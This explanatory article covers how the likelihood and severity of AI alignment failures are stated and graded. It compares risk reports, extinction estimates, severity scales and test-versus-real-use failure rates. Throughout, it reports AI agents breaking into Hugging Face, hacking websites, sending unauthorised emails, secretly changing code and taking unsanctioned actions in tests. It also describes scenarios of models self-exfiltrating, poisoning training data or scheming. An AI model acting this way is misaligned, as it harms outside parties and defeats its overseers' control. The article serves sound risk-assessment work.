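# Communicating the Probability and Severity of AI Alignment Failures

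## What a statement about alignment risk has to convey

An AI alignment failure occurs when an AI system acts on aims or dispositions that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. Such failures range from an assistant sending an unauthorised email to a hypothetical future system permanently escaping human control and killing very many people. Communicating the risk means saying how likely these outcomes are and how bad each would be. AI companies do this in periodic assessments of their own models, and researchers do it in personal estimates. Journalists and officials relay these assessments and estimates, usually in shortened form.

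### Two statements from one company

Two statements about alignment risk came out of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, within a month in 2026. On 14 August, Anthropic published a Risk Report, its periodic self-assessment of catastrophic risks. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. On 8 September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

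Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic that day. Coxon had worked on pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that his post had over 150 million views two days later.

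Hubinger held both views, although "low" and "more than 10%" can look like a company telling the public one thing while its own specialist believes another. Gaydio reported that he also wrote that "the risk from present models is low". Hubinger had been an internal reviewer of the pilot version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible".

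The two statements are compatible mainly because they refer to different systems. Anthropic rated its present models, including "Model 2", an internal model it does not plan to release. Hubinger was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which he thinks could arise once AI systems build smarter versions of themselves. His statement also covers AI from any company.

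The two statements also concern different outcomes, which makes them harder to reconcile. Anthropic rated catastrophic harm, a wide class of which extinction is the extreme case. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the routes Anthropic considered, which include a model undermining safety research, poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company's control. For the same systems over the same period, a wide class of outcomes is at least as probable as any member of it. Calling catastrophe improbable while giving extinction a one-in-ten chance is therefore coherent only if the extinction estimate covers other systems and a longer period, as Hubinger's does.

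His period runs to September 2036, but Anthropic gave no end date for its verdict. When it updated the verdict for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, it said only that it now considered the risk low rather than very low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Such a rating applies to particular models and goes out of date as new ones replace them.

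Finally, the Risk Report states the company's formal position, while Hubinger's number is his own estimate. He began his post with "we" when he said that AI could kill everyone, but switched to "I personally" for the number, and Financial Express correctly told its readers that the figure is not an official Anthropic forecast. A reader who saw only the August rating would therefore have learned nothing about what Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, expects from future systems. thezvi was mostly grateful for the Risk Report but wished that Anthropic had also projected the risks from future systems.

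### What retelling did to them

Several retellings shortened the time horizon of Hubinger's estimate. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* keeps "within the next decade" in its body, but the summary at the top says "this decade" and credits the estimate to "researchers" in the plural. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger word for word, then a few lines later restates his claim as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". The error most likely came from Coxon's post, which mentioned the end of the decade but gave no number. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that evening of "the next few years" and "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", also without a number. Axios opened its story by merging all three statements into a warning about "this decade".

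The slip changes the claim a good deal. If the yearly chance were constant, 10% over ten years would mean about 1% a year and about 4% by the autumn of 2030. Conversely, 10% by the autumn of 2030 would imply about 23% over the full ten years. Hubinger gave no yearly rate, and he may well not think it constant, since he is worried about systems that do not exist yet. His figure for 2030 is therefore unknown.

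Other retellings altered the number or the strength of the claim:

- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than". The article's description also added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that is absent from the sentence with the number.
- Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote of a "non-zero chance", a phrase that would fit one in a billion equally well.
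- The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) has no period at all.
- MyJoyOnline carried the estimate as a fact ("there is a greater than 10% chance"), where a nearly identical text at GDN Online has "he believes there is".
- The headline of Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, turned one employee's estimate into a threat by his employer.

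The August statement was understood little better. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), Anthropic was withholding Model 2 because of misalignment and cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic's own explanation, in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, was that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release. thezvi thought either reason was plausible. Anthropic also used its own risk label inconsistently. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the summary had "low" where the body had "very low". Seven weeks later, the difference between those two labels was the main news in the Risk Report.

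### The terms

The definition of an alignment failure at the start of this section excludes honest mistakes, where a system pursues the right aim badly, and deliberate misuse by people, though both also cause harm. Researchers make roughly the same distinction. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a dissertation, describes agents that pursue goals diverging from their operators' intentions. Anthropic's definition, which thezvi reproduces, is stricter and more unusual. It applies to a computation inside a model that meets two conditions. The first is that a reasonable person who fully understood the computation would find it unethical, illegal, plainly objectionable or contrary to the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The second is that the computation affects the model's output or plausibly could, so a failure in this sense may leave no visible trace.

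Which failures count as misalignment depends on how the term is defined. thezvi relays an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that an AI that is merely sloppy when it launches other agents or trains a new model can produce a misaligned system without being misaligned itself. thezvi also complains that Anthropic's scenarios concentrate on intentional harm, while much of the damage in the summer's best-known incident, described below, was incidental. He still counts that incident as misalignment.

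**Severity** is how many people an outcome harms, how badly, and how hard the harm is to stop or reverse. A minor failure is noticed and easily corrected. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to finish a task, according to an Anthropic report quoted by NDTV. A serious failure occurred in July 2026, when some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI broke into another company, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, during a test of how far they would go to solve a problem. It was serious because the agents breached an outside party's real systems, though the attack was contained.

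No catastrophic alignment failure is on record, so an example of one has to be a scenario. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. Axios quotes him in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. "Catastrophic" here means the top band of severity. Sources set the threshold for that band differently, so a statement that uses the word has to specify the threshold.

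**Probability** can mean an observed frequency or a degree of belief. According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests and found 141,006 occasions on which a model had unintended access to the open internet, and three incidents in which models hacked real websites. That frequency, about one incident per 47,000 occasions, describes only those tests. Hubinger's 10% is a credence, a person's degree of belief, about an event with no past record. Both can be written as percentages, so readers who see them in the same article can't tell them apart unless the writer explains which is which.

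The **horizon** is the period to which a probability applies. A probability of extinction has no definite meaning without one, because the chance that extinction has happened by a given date can only grow as the date gets later.

A **severity distribution** assigns a probability to every level of severity. One way to build it is to choose a horizon and sort the possible futures by the worst alignment failure in each. Each future then belongs to exactly one level, so the probabilities add up to 100%. Hubinger's post gives the probability of only one level, more than 10% for extinction by 2036. It does not divide the remaining probability, less than 90%, among a decade of minor faults, a decade with serious incidents and a catastrophe that people survive. Two researchers could agree on the probability of extinction and disagree about the probability of every other level.

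People can disagree about the probability of extinction and still expect a bad decade. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, and treats AI-caused disasters such as cyber attacks as a separate matter with its own probabilities. He gives Hubinger credit for at least naming the outcome. Many speakers do not, and different levels of harm are then confused. Shendruk defines p(doom), an informal shorthand, as the probability of extinction, and her table of p(doom) figures lists 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But Amodei told Axios there is a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

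### Who uses such statements

To decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards, and whether to keep training it, developers need to know the risk that particular system poses over the coming months. The August rating describes this kind of risk.

Lawmakers have to look further ahead. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules. In Britain, Darren Jones, formerly chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's comments when he called for a multinational treaty on AI. A rating of the models in use in July 2026 is of little use in judging either proposal. Regulators who supervise today's companies do need such ratings, and they have to judge how far to trust them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* values the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.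 In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills relevant to this weakness, one on independent verification of AI systems and one on a registry of AI auditors.

Members of the public decide which products to use, how much to entrust to them and what to demand of politicians. Someone deciding whether to let an AI agent manage a mailbox needs to know how often agents send emails without permission. A probability of extinction by 2036 doesn't help with that decision, but it may be almost all the same person cares about when voting. Axios compared Hubinger's estimate to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison at least distinguishes the current aircraft from those not yet built.

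### Why the task is hard

There is plenty of evidence about small failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report four kinds of alignment failure in simulations beyond the cases already described, including agents that secretly changed code and agents that helped users commit fraud. Researchers built the situations in these simulations, so the results don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of real incidents, has over 1,600 entries, but that total doesn't show how many were alignment failures, because it also includes other harms. Shendruk's examples from the database and recent news include a self-driving car that struck a child and a fraud in which scammers used a faked video of a prime minister. The car may simply have made a mistake, and the fraud was human misuse.

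Records also depend on somebody looking for failures. Anthropic found its three hacking incidents only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. For this reason, thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice if its models were misbehaving more widely. That doubt carries some weight because the argument for a low rating relies on failures not having been found.

There is no record of the largest outcomes. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Scribner summarises it, found that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. That is reassuring about the present, but the estimates that alarmed people in September concerned systems nobody has built. Shendruk points out that aviation safety figures rest on more than a century of flights, while extinction estimates have no comparable data. She concludes that the 10% is a hunch and should carry no authority,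 which many researchers dispute. Either way, anyone who describes the full distribution has to rely on counted events for the smaller harms and personal judgement for the largest, and has to tell the reader which estimates are based on judgement.

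## Severity scales for alignment failures

People who call an alignment failure severe may mean that it did a great deal of harm, that it was hard to stop or undo, or that it could easily have ended much worse. A failure is often severe in one of these senses but not in another. An AI system that copied itself onto outside servers and then sat idle would have harmed nobody, but its developers might never get rid of it. An agent that got into a hospital's network and left without touching anything would have done almost no damage, but the hospital would be right to treat the break-in as serious.

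Realised severity is the harm that happened, and potential severity is the harm that could have followed from the same event in less favourable circumstances. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which proposes rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, divides irreversibility into four layers: containing the incident, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology and restoring the society around it. After a campaign of fake videos in an election, for example, technicians might delete every copy and secure every account, but this would not undo the effect on the election.

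Some severity scales combine harm and permanence in a single grade. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification of harm as imperceptible, endurable or crushing. Crushing harm means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life, while endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin quality of life. A disaster that ruined people's lives for five years and then ended fits neither description well. Grading harm and permanence separately avoids this problem.

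### Four scales and their thresholds

Two of the scales in the table below grade harm. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), which builds on a taxonomy of AI harms from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The table shows the thresholds from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the scale for a panel of experts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out six Harm Severity Levels for people who assess in advance what an AI system might do.

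The other two scales are about loss of control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of it. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), sets out five warning levels above a normal state.

| Scale | Level | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
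| Five-level harm scale, as adapted by Saeri and colleagues | 1 (negligible) and 2 | Below one casualty and below $1 million |
| | 3, substantial | 1–99 casualties, or $1 million–$100 million |
| | 4, severe | From there up to 1 million deaths, or $100 million–$10 billion |
| | 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion |
| Harm Severity Levels, Wisakanto and colleagues | 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1+ deaths, or $10 million+ |
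| | 2, tragic | 20+ deaths, or $200 million+ |
| | 3, severe | 700+ deaths, or $7 billion+ |
| | 4, devastating | 40,000+ deaths, or $40 billion+ (as printed) |
| | 5, extreme | 3.5 million+ deaths, or $35 trillion+ |
| | 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million+ deaths, or $400 trillion+ |
| Degrees of loss of control, Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain |
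| | Bounded | Great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain |
| | Strict | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction |
| Warning levels, IST | 0 | No warning signs observed |
| | 1 | Signs only in research or controlled evaluations |
| | 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| | 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
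| | 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| | 5 | Control fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

Severity scales set very different thresholds for the same word. "Severe" can begin at about a hundred casualties or at 700 deaths. "Catastrophic" begins above a million deaths for Saeri and colleagues and at 500 million for Wisakanto and colleagues. In the American military standard MIL-STD-882E, which *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) reproduces, a mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a single death. An engineer trained on that standard and a researcher thinking of extinction could both say "catastrophic" and mean outcomes that differ by billions of deaths.

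Wide bands also hide large differences in harm. On the five-level scale, an accident that kills 200 people gets the same grade as one that kills 900,000. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends finer bands, such as 0–10 and 11–100 deaths, and points to CSET's severity tables as a worked example. Finer bands would help people grade past incidents, but they would help much less with forecasts, because few assessors could defend a choice between neighbouring bands.

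### Grading harm of different kinds

The tracker does not give an incident one overall grade. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how a language model reads the reports of each incident and rates the harm separately in ten categories:

- death, injury and other physical harm
- harm to infrastructure
- harm to property
- lost money
- harm to the environment
- content that is toxic or malicious
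- unequal treatment of people
- violations of human or civil rights
- harm to democratic norms
- loss of privacy

The model summarises the incident and lists the harms, then rates their severity in a separate step. It doesn't see the original commentary when rating, because the commentary had contributed to misclassifications. In spot-checks, roughly 20% of incidents may have received a rating one or two points away from a human's. Two points on this scale separate substantial from catastrophic, so a single automated rating is weak evidence. Mylius asks readers to treat patterns in the data as illustrative for now. The ratings differ from human ones most often in qualitative categories, such as harm to democratic norms, where there is no number to check against.

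Wisakanto and colleagues want each severity level to be equally bad across different types of harm, whereas Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm. They started with deaths and translated each level into financial losses, lost jobs, environmental damage, geopolitical effects and social disruption. They also tie the levels to familiar events, from a bad multi-car crash at level 1 through a plane crash, the September 11 attacks and the Iraq War to a third world war at level 6. An assessor can then compare a scenario with these events, which is probably easier than estimating deaths from scratch.

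Two entries in their table look like misprints. Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all list about $10 million of damage per death, but the $40 billion at level 4 is only $1 million per death. Level 5 also lists 15,000 people unemployed for a year or more, far fewer than the 12 million at level 4. The death counts are therefore the safer guide at both levels.

Treating different harms as equally severe is a value judgement, and these judgements differ widely between scales. At the threshold of catastrophe, Saeri and colleagues equate a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Wisakanto and colleagues use $10 million per death at most levels, a hundred times as much. The draft scale for Saeri and colleagues' expert panel had set the threshold for catastrophic loss at $10 billion, but people who tried it out thought this too low compared with the other levels. Raising the threshold left losses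 between $10 billion and $100 billion outside every level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this gap but decided that a sixth level would burden the experts more than it would improve the measurement.

They also admit that their levels may not be equally severe across kinds of harm. For example, they group authoritarian lock-in with a million deaths but say it might belong closer to a hundred million. Experts rating the same risk may also have had different harms in mind, perhaps because money was the easiest to quantify. A writer who reports that an outcome is "level 5" should therefore name the harm, because level 5 includes both a $120 billion market loss and the end of democracy, which hardly anyone would think equally bad.

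Scoring harm in separate categories creates a problem because there is no agreed way to combine the scores. Gomez and colleagues tried their rules on ten incidents. Two of these, involving non-consensual deepfake images and psychological harm to chatbot users, scored 3 in several categories but never reached 4, although regulators had plainly treated both as severe. Elsewhere in the paper, Gomez and colleagues rate the deepfakes 4 to 5 when they count millions of images as one event, but rate an individual image 2 to 3. The grade therefore depends heavily on what the grader counts as one incident. This matters for alignment failures because a single faulty disposition in a widely used model could cause a small harm in a very large number of conversations.

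### Grading loss of control

Stix and colleagues took twelve scenarios from the literature on loss of control and plotted them by severity and persistence, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They define severity as how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence as how difficult the harm is to interrupt. They separate Deviation from Bounded Loss of Control using a threshold of economic damage that American agencies use to identify national-level events. They add that none of their boundaries should be taken as exact.

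Treating persistence as a separate axis is the main advance over the harm scales, but the three named degrees lose some of that benefit. They get worse on both axes together, so an event that is high on one axis and low on the other does not clearly fit any of them. For example, the idle copy on outside servers is too hard to contain to be a Deviation, but it has not caused the great damage that defines Bounded Loss of Control. For such an event, the position on the graph is more informative than the name.

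The scale also has a gap at the top. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Their most severe degree therefore mainly covers extinction, and the graph omits a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over their own affairs. Many researchers who worry about AI regard that future as an existential catastrophe too.

IST borrowed its approach from intelligence agencies, which watch for signs of a coming threat and raise the warning level as the signs accumulate. It lists seven signs:

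- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of a goal that training instilled by mistake
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

The lower warning levels depend on where and how often people have seen these signs, and harm becomes a criterion only at level 4. A rise from level 1 to level 2 can therefore mean that a behaviour has appeared outside the laboratory without getting any worse. Several research findings of the same sign are also enough for level 2, even if no deployed system has shown it.

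This mixture makes sense for an alarm, since officials want to hear about mounting evidence before anyone gets hurt. It works badly as a measure of severity, because a frightening result in a controlled test stays at level 1 while a trivial oddity in a released product counts as level 2.

IST has also described the step from level 3 to level 4 in two different ways. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the scale's designers, said the step depends on whether the situation can still be reversed. The published criteria for level 4 do not mention reversibility, and ineffective corrective measures appear only at level 5. Verma also placed several converging signs at level 3, whereas the published list puts three or more in a single case at level 4. Two careful people could therefore follow IST's guidance and grade the same incident differently.

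The underlying concept is also unsettled. When Stix and colleagues reviewed definitions of loss of control, they found disagreement about whether it requires an AI more intelligent than people, whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether they could regain it. The International AI Safety Report implies that people have no clear path back, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill from the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a far broader definition, which includes any scenario in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers an assistant that sends one email against instructions. Stix and colleagues worry that loose usage will lead to "crying wolf" and make people sceptical of real losses of control.

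*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. *Risk Tiers*, by Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), says the severity of such incidents is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. When severity can't be quantified, it suggests choosing a few representative disaster scenarios, making the full scenario the top tier and putting partial versions of it in lower tiers. Assessors would not have to invent figures, but they could only grade events that resemble a disaster someone has already imagined.

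### Three cases on the four scales

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a good test case for severity scales because it was plainly serious but did limited damage. OpenAI was running its models in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off, to measure how well they could attack computer systems. According to its report, the models' actions were unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. The agents got out of the environment and into Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 workers that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* adds that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

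The damage seems to have gone little further. The agents also got into four accounts at other services, but OpenAI has seen no evidence of a broader impact on those, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Hugging Face believes the agents were only trying to get the answers to the test.

On the five-level scale, the grade for financial loss depends on the cost of the clean-up, and a cost between $1 million and $100 million would be graded 3. Privacy needs a separate grade. Gomez and colleagues gave 2 to 3 to a comparable case, in which a platform for AI agents had left its database exposed, and the same range seems about right here. On the scale of Wisakanto and colleagues, the intrusion reaches the lowest level only if it cost at least $10 million. That scale was built for large risks to society, so it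 does not cover most of the alignment failures that have happened so far.

The incident best fits the Deviation grade for control. The agents spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI has since deactivated the research model mainly responsible and cut off researchers' access to it. But OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after the breach came to light, so its own monitoring cannot have stopped the agents. An event can be short because people interrupted it or because the system had finished what it was doing, and a grade for persistence should distinguish the two.

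The incident doesn't fit clearly into any one of IST's levels. The agents were in a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1, but they acted on another company's live systems, which suggests level 2. The harm was measurable, which is one of the criteria for level 4. At least two of the seven signs were arguably present, since the agents gained access nobody had granted them and coordinated with one another without human direction.

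Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails to finish a task. Suppose the recipient of one deletes it and no lasting harm follows. The harm is negligible, so the email rates 1 on the five-level scale and is too small for the scale of Wisakanto and colleagues. It is a Deviation, because the user can contain it by apologising and withdrawing the assistant's access. On IST's scale it is level 1 if it happened in a test and level 2 if it happened in ordinary use. An email that the user had approved, but that contained a harmless typo, would also rate 1 on a scale of harm, even though only the unauthorised email is an alignment failure, because the assistant exceeded its authority in sending it.

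The last case is a harmful act inside a simulation. In the experiments by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, some agents helped users commit fraud, but the situations were invented and nobody lost any money. Neither harm scale applies because no actual harm occurred. The degrees of loss of control do not fit well either, since they describe events in the world. Only IST's levels cover this case, as level 1 if the finding is isolated or level 2 if several studies converge on the same sign. These levels do not depend on how serious the simulated act is, so a simulated murder would get the same grade as simulated fraud.

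The table gathers these results. The grades come from applying the published criteria to the cases and are not official ratings.

| Case | Five-level harm scale | Harm Severity Levels | Degree of loss of control | IST warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Probably 2–3 | None, unless damage reached $10 million | Deviation | 1, 2 or 4 |
| Unauthorised email, no lasting harm | 1 | None | Deviation | 1 in a test, 2 in ordinary use |
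| Fraud inside a simulation | None | None | None | 1, or 2 if several studies converge |

Two of the four scales give the break-in and the stray email the same rating, assuming the break-in cost less than $10 million. The five-level scale puts them only a point or two apart. Avcioglu reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". That phrase refers to what might happen next time, and none of the four scales rates a past event on that.

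### A second grade for near misses

In workplace safety, *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments* (2022) describes a method that grades every incident twice on a scale from 0 to 5, once for the injury that occurred and once for the worst injury that could have occurred. Level 4 is one death and level 5 is several. If a hammer falls from a scaffold and lands beside a worker, the actual grade is 0 and the potential grade is 4. A site manager who saw only the actual grades would miss the danger, even after a month of such incidents. *Methodology for Testing and Evaluation of Safety Analytics Approaches* (2022) similarly criticizes grading injuries by the medical treatment they need, calling such measures myopic.

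Gomez and colleagues point out that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and that banking rules treat near-miss data as part of managing risk. They rated the realised harm from the agent platform's exposed database at 2 to 3, and the potential harm if somebody had exploited it at 4 to 5.

Rules for reporting AI incidents mostly apply only after harm has occurred. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues note that the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, counts as a critical incident under that law only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. In their reading, the law requires no confirmed harm in only one case, when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls.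 Their own framework escalates some events immediately, including loss of developer control, but a case of "strategic misalignment by autonomous agent" was graded only as an alert, the middle of three outcomes.

A potential grade for the Hugging Face intrusion would be higher than 2 or 3, because agents with the same access could have wanted to do damage or could have tampered with files that other companies rely on. One bad change to widely used software can cause large losses. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which affected 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. A loss of that size is level 4 on the five-level scale. A fair summary of the intrusion might then be "realised 2–3, potential 4 if the agents had meant to cause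 damage".

The condition at the end of that summary is essential because potential severity depends on which circumstances the grader changes. With enough changes, almost any failure of a capable AI system ends in extinction, and if every incident gets the top potential grade, the grade stops being useful. The most defensible practice is to keep the act as it was, change one circumstance and say which one. The grader could suppose that the email had confidential records attached, or that the simulated fraud involved a real bank account. In the fraud case, the grader should also mention that the agents might have behaved differently with real money.

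A potential grade records how bad a plausible variant of an incident would have been, but not how likely that variant was or whether such incidents make a disaster more probable. It should come with a note on why the harm stayed small. If a safeguard worked, that is some reassurance about the next incident. But at Hugging Face, the harm apparently stayed small in large part because the agents were looking for test answers, which is no reassurance about agents with other goals.

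### Who decides what counts as "severe harm"

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that six outside reviewers found no definition of "severe harm" in DeepMind's case and no explanation of why it leaves out lesser harms.

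In other work, DeepMind had described severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". It added that whether a given harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and is a question for society. This position has some merit, since a company that profits from a technology is badly placed to say how many deaths from it would be tolerable. Caputo and colleagues likewise call setting risk levels an important political question, and note that, without regulation, companies currently decide it themselves.

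The reviewers replied that society has no consensus, so the company has to state what scale of harm its argument covers for outsiders to be able to check it. They adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. OpenAI's threshold is the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a much higher financial threshold than the reviewers'. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still finds it vague, partly because OpenAI does not apply it to specific risks or attach probabilities to them.

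Even the reviewers did not apply their $1 billion threshold for severe harm consistently. To show that such harm does not require great stealth, they cited CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software update. That loss is less than half the threshold. The error does little damage to their argument, since the CrowdStrike example supports the same point, but readers can notice it only because the reviewers stated their threshold.

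DeepMind's reason also conflates whether a billion-dollar loss is acceptable with whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause one. The first question may well be for society to settle, but the second is factual, and DeepMind is better placed than almost anyone to assess it. The company could make its case separately for losses of $1 billion and $100 billion, and for a hundred deaths and a million, and let others decide which of these count as "severe".

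## What a stated probability refers to

"The probability of misalignment is 10%" can mean four different things. It can mean that an AI system misbehaved in one test run out of ten, or that it misbehaves in one ordinary use out of ten. It can also mean a one-in-ten chance of at least one failure over many uses. Or it can express someone's belief that a particular event, such as a catastrophe before 2036, has a one-in-ten chance of happening. These probabilities rest on different evidence, and they can differ greatly for the same system.

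| Number | What is counted | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per test run | Runs with a failure, out of all runs of a particular test | The records of the test |
| Rate in real use | Uses with a failure, out of all ordinary uses | Monitoring of real work, or simulations built from it |
| Chance of at least one failure | Nothing directly, since it is a calculation | A rate, a number of uses and an assumption about how failures are related |
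| Credence about a single event | Nothing | Arguments, trends and the judgement of the person who states it |

### Rates in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models under deliberately permissive conditions. In July 2026, it set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with open internet access and without the filters that normally block attacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

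Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. Nineteen actions in 122 runs is about 0.16 actions per run, but that isn't a 16% chance of misbehaviour, because some runs contained more than one action. The 8% combines results from the seven models AISI tested and doesn't describe any particular one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less, the overall figure would probably have been higher.

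The runs were also connected. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused the accounts and materials it left behind. Ten connected failures are weaker evidence about a rate than ten independent ones. In some runs, the agent concluded that the task had no permitted solution because of a mistake in the instructions, but AISI also saw the behaviour in runs with sound instructions.

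AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, in a simulation based on cases like these. The filters were off again, but the simulation had no access to live systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

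A small change in the instructions can greatly change such a rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, Astra misbehaved on the task in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% is well below the 29.2% that AISI published later, presumably because the two figures cover different sets of tests.

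Even the ranking of the models depends on the test, so quoting only one result could make either model look like the more dangerous one. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra extremely difficult cybersecurity problems and deliberately included a forbidden shortcut. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attempt at the shortcut in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to misbehave.

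These rates do not measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. The testers chose hard tasks, removed safeguards and looked for particular kinds of misconduct, while most people ask a model for help with an email or a spreadsheet. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside tests. Its results do establish that the behaviour is possible and under which conditions it becomes more or less common.

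### Rates in real use

To calculate a failure rate in real use, a developer has to count both the uses and the failures, and the count of failures will miss any that nobody noticed.

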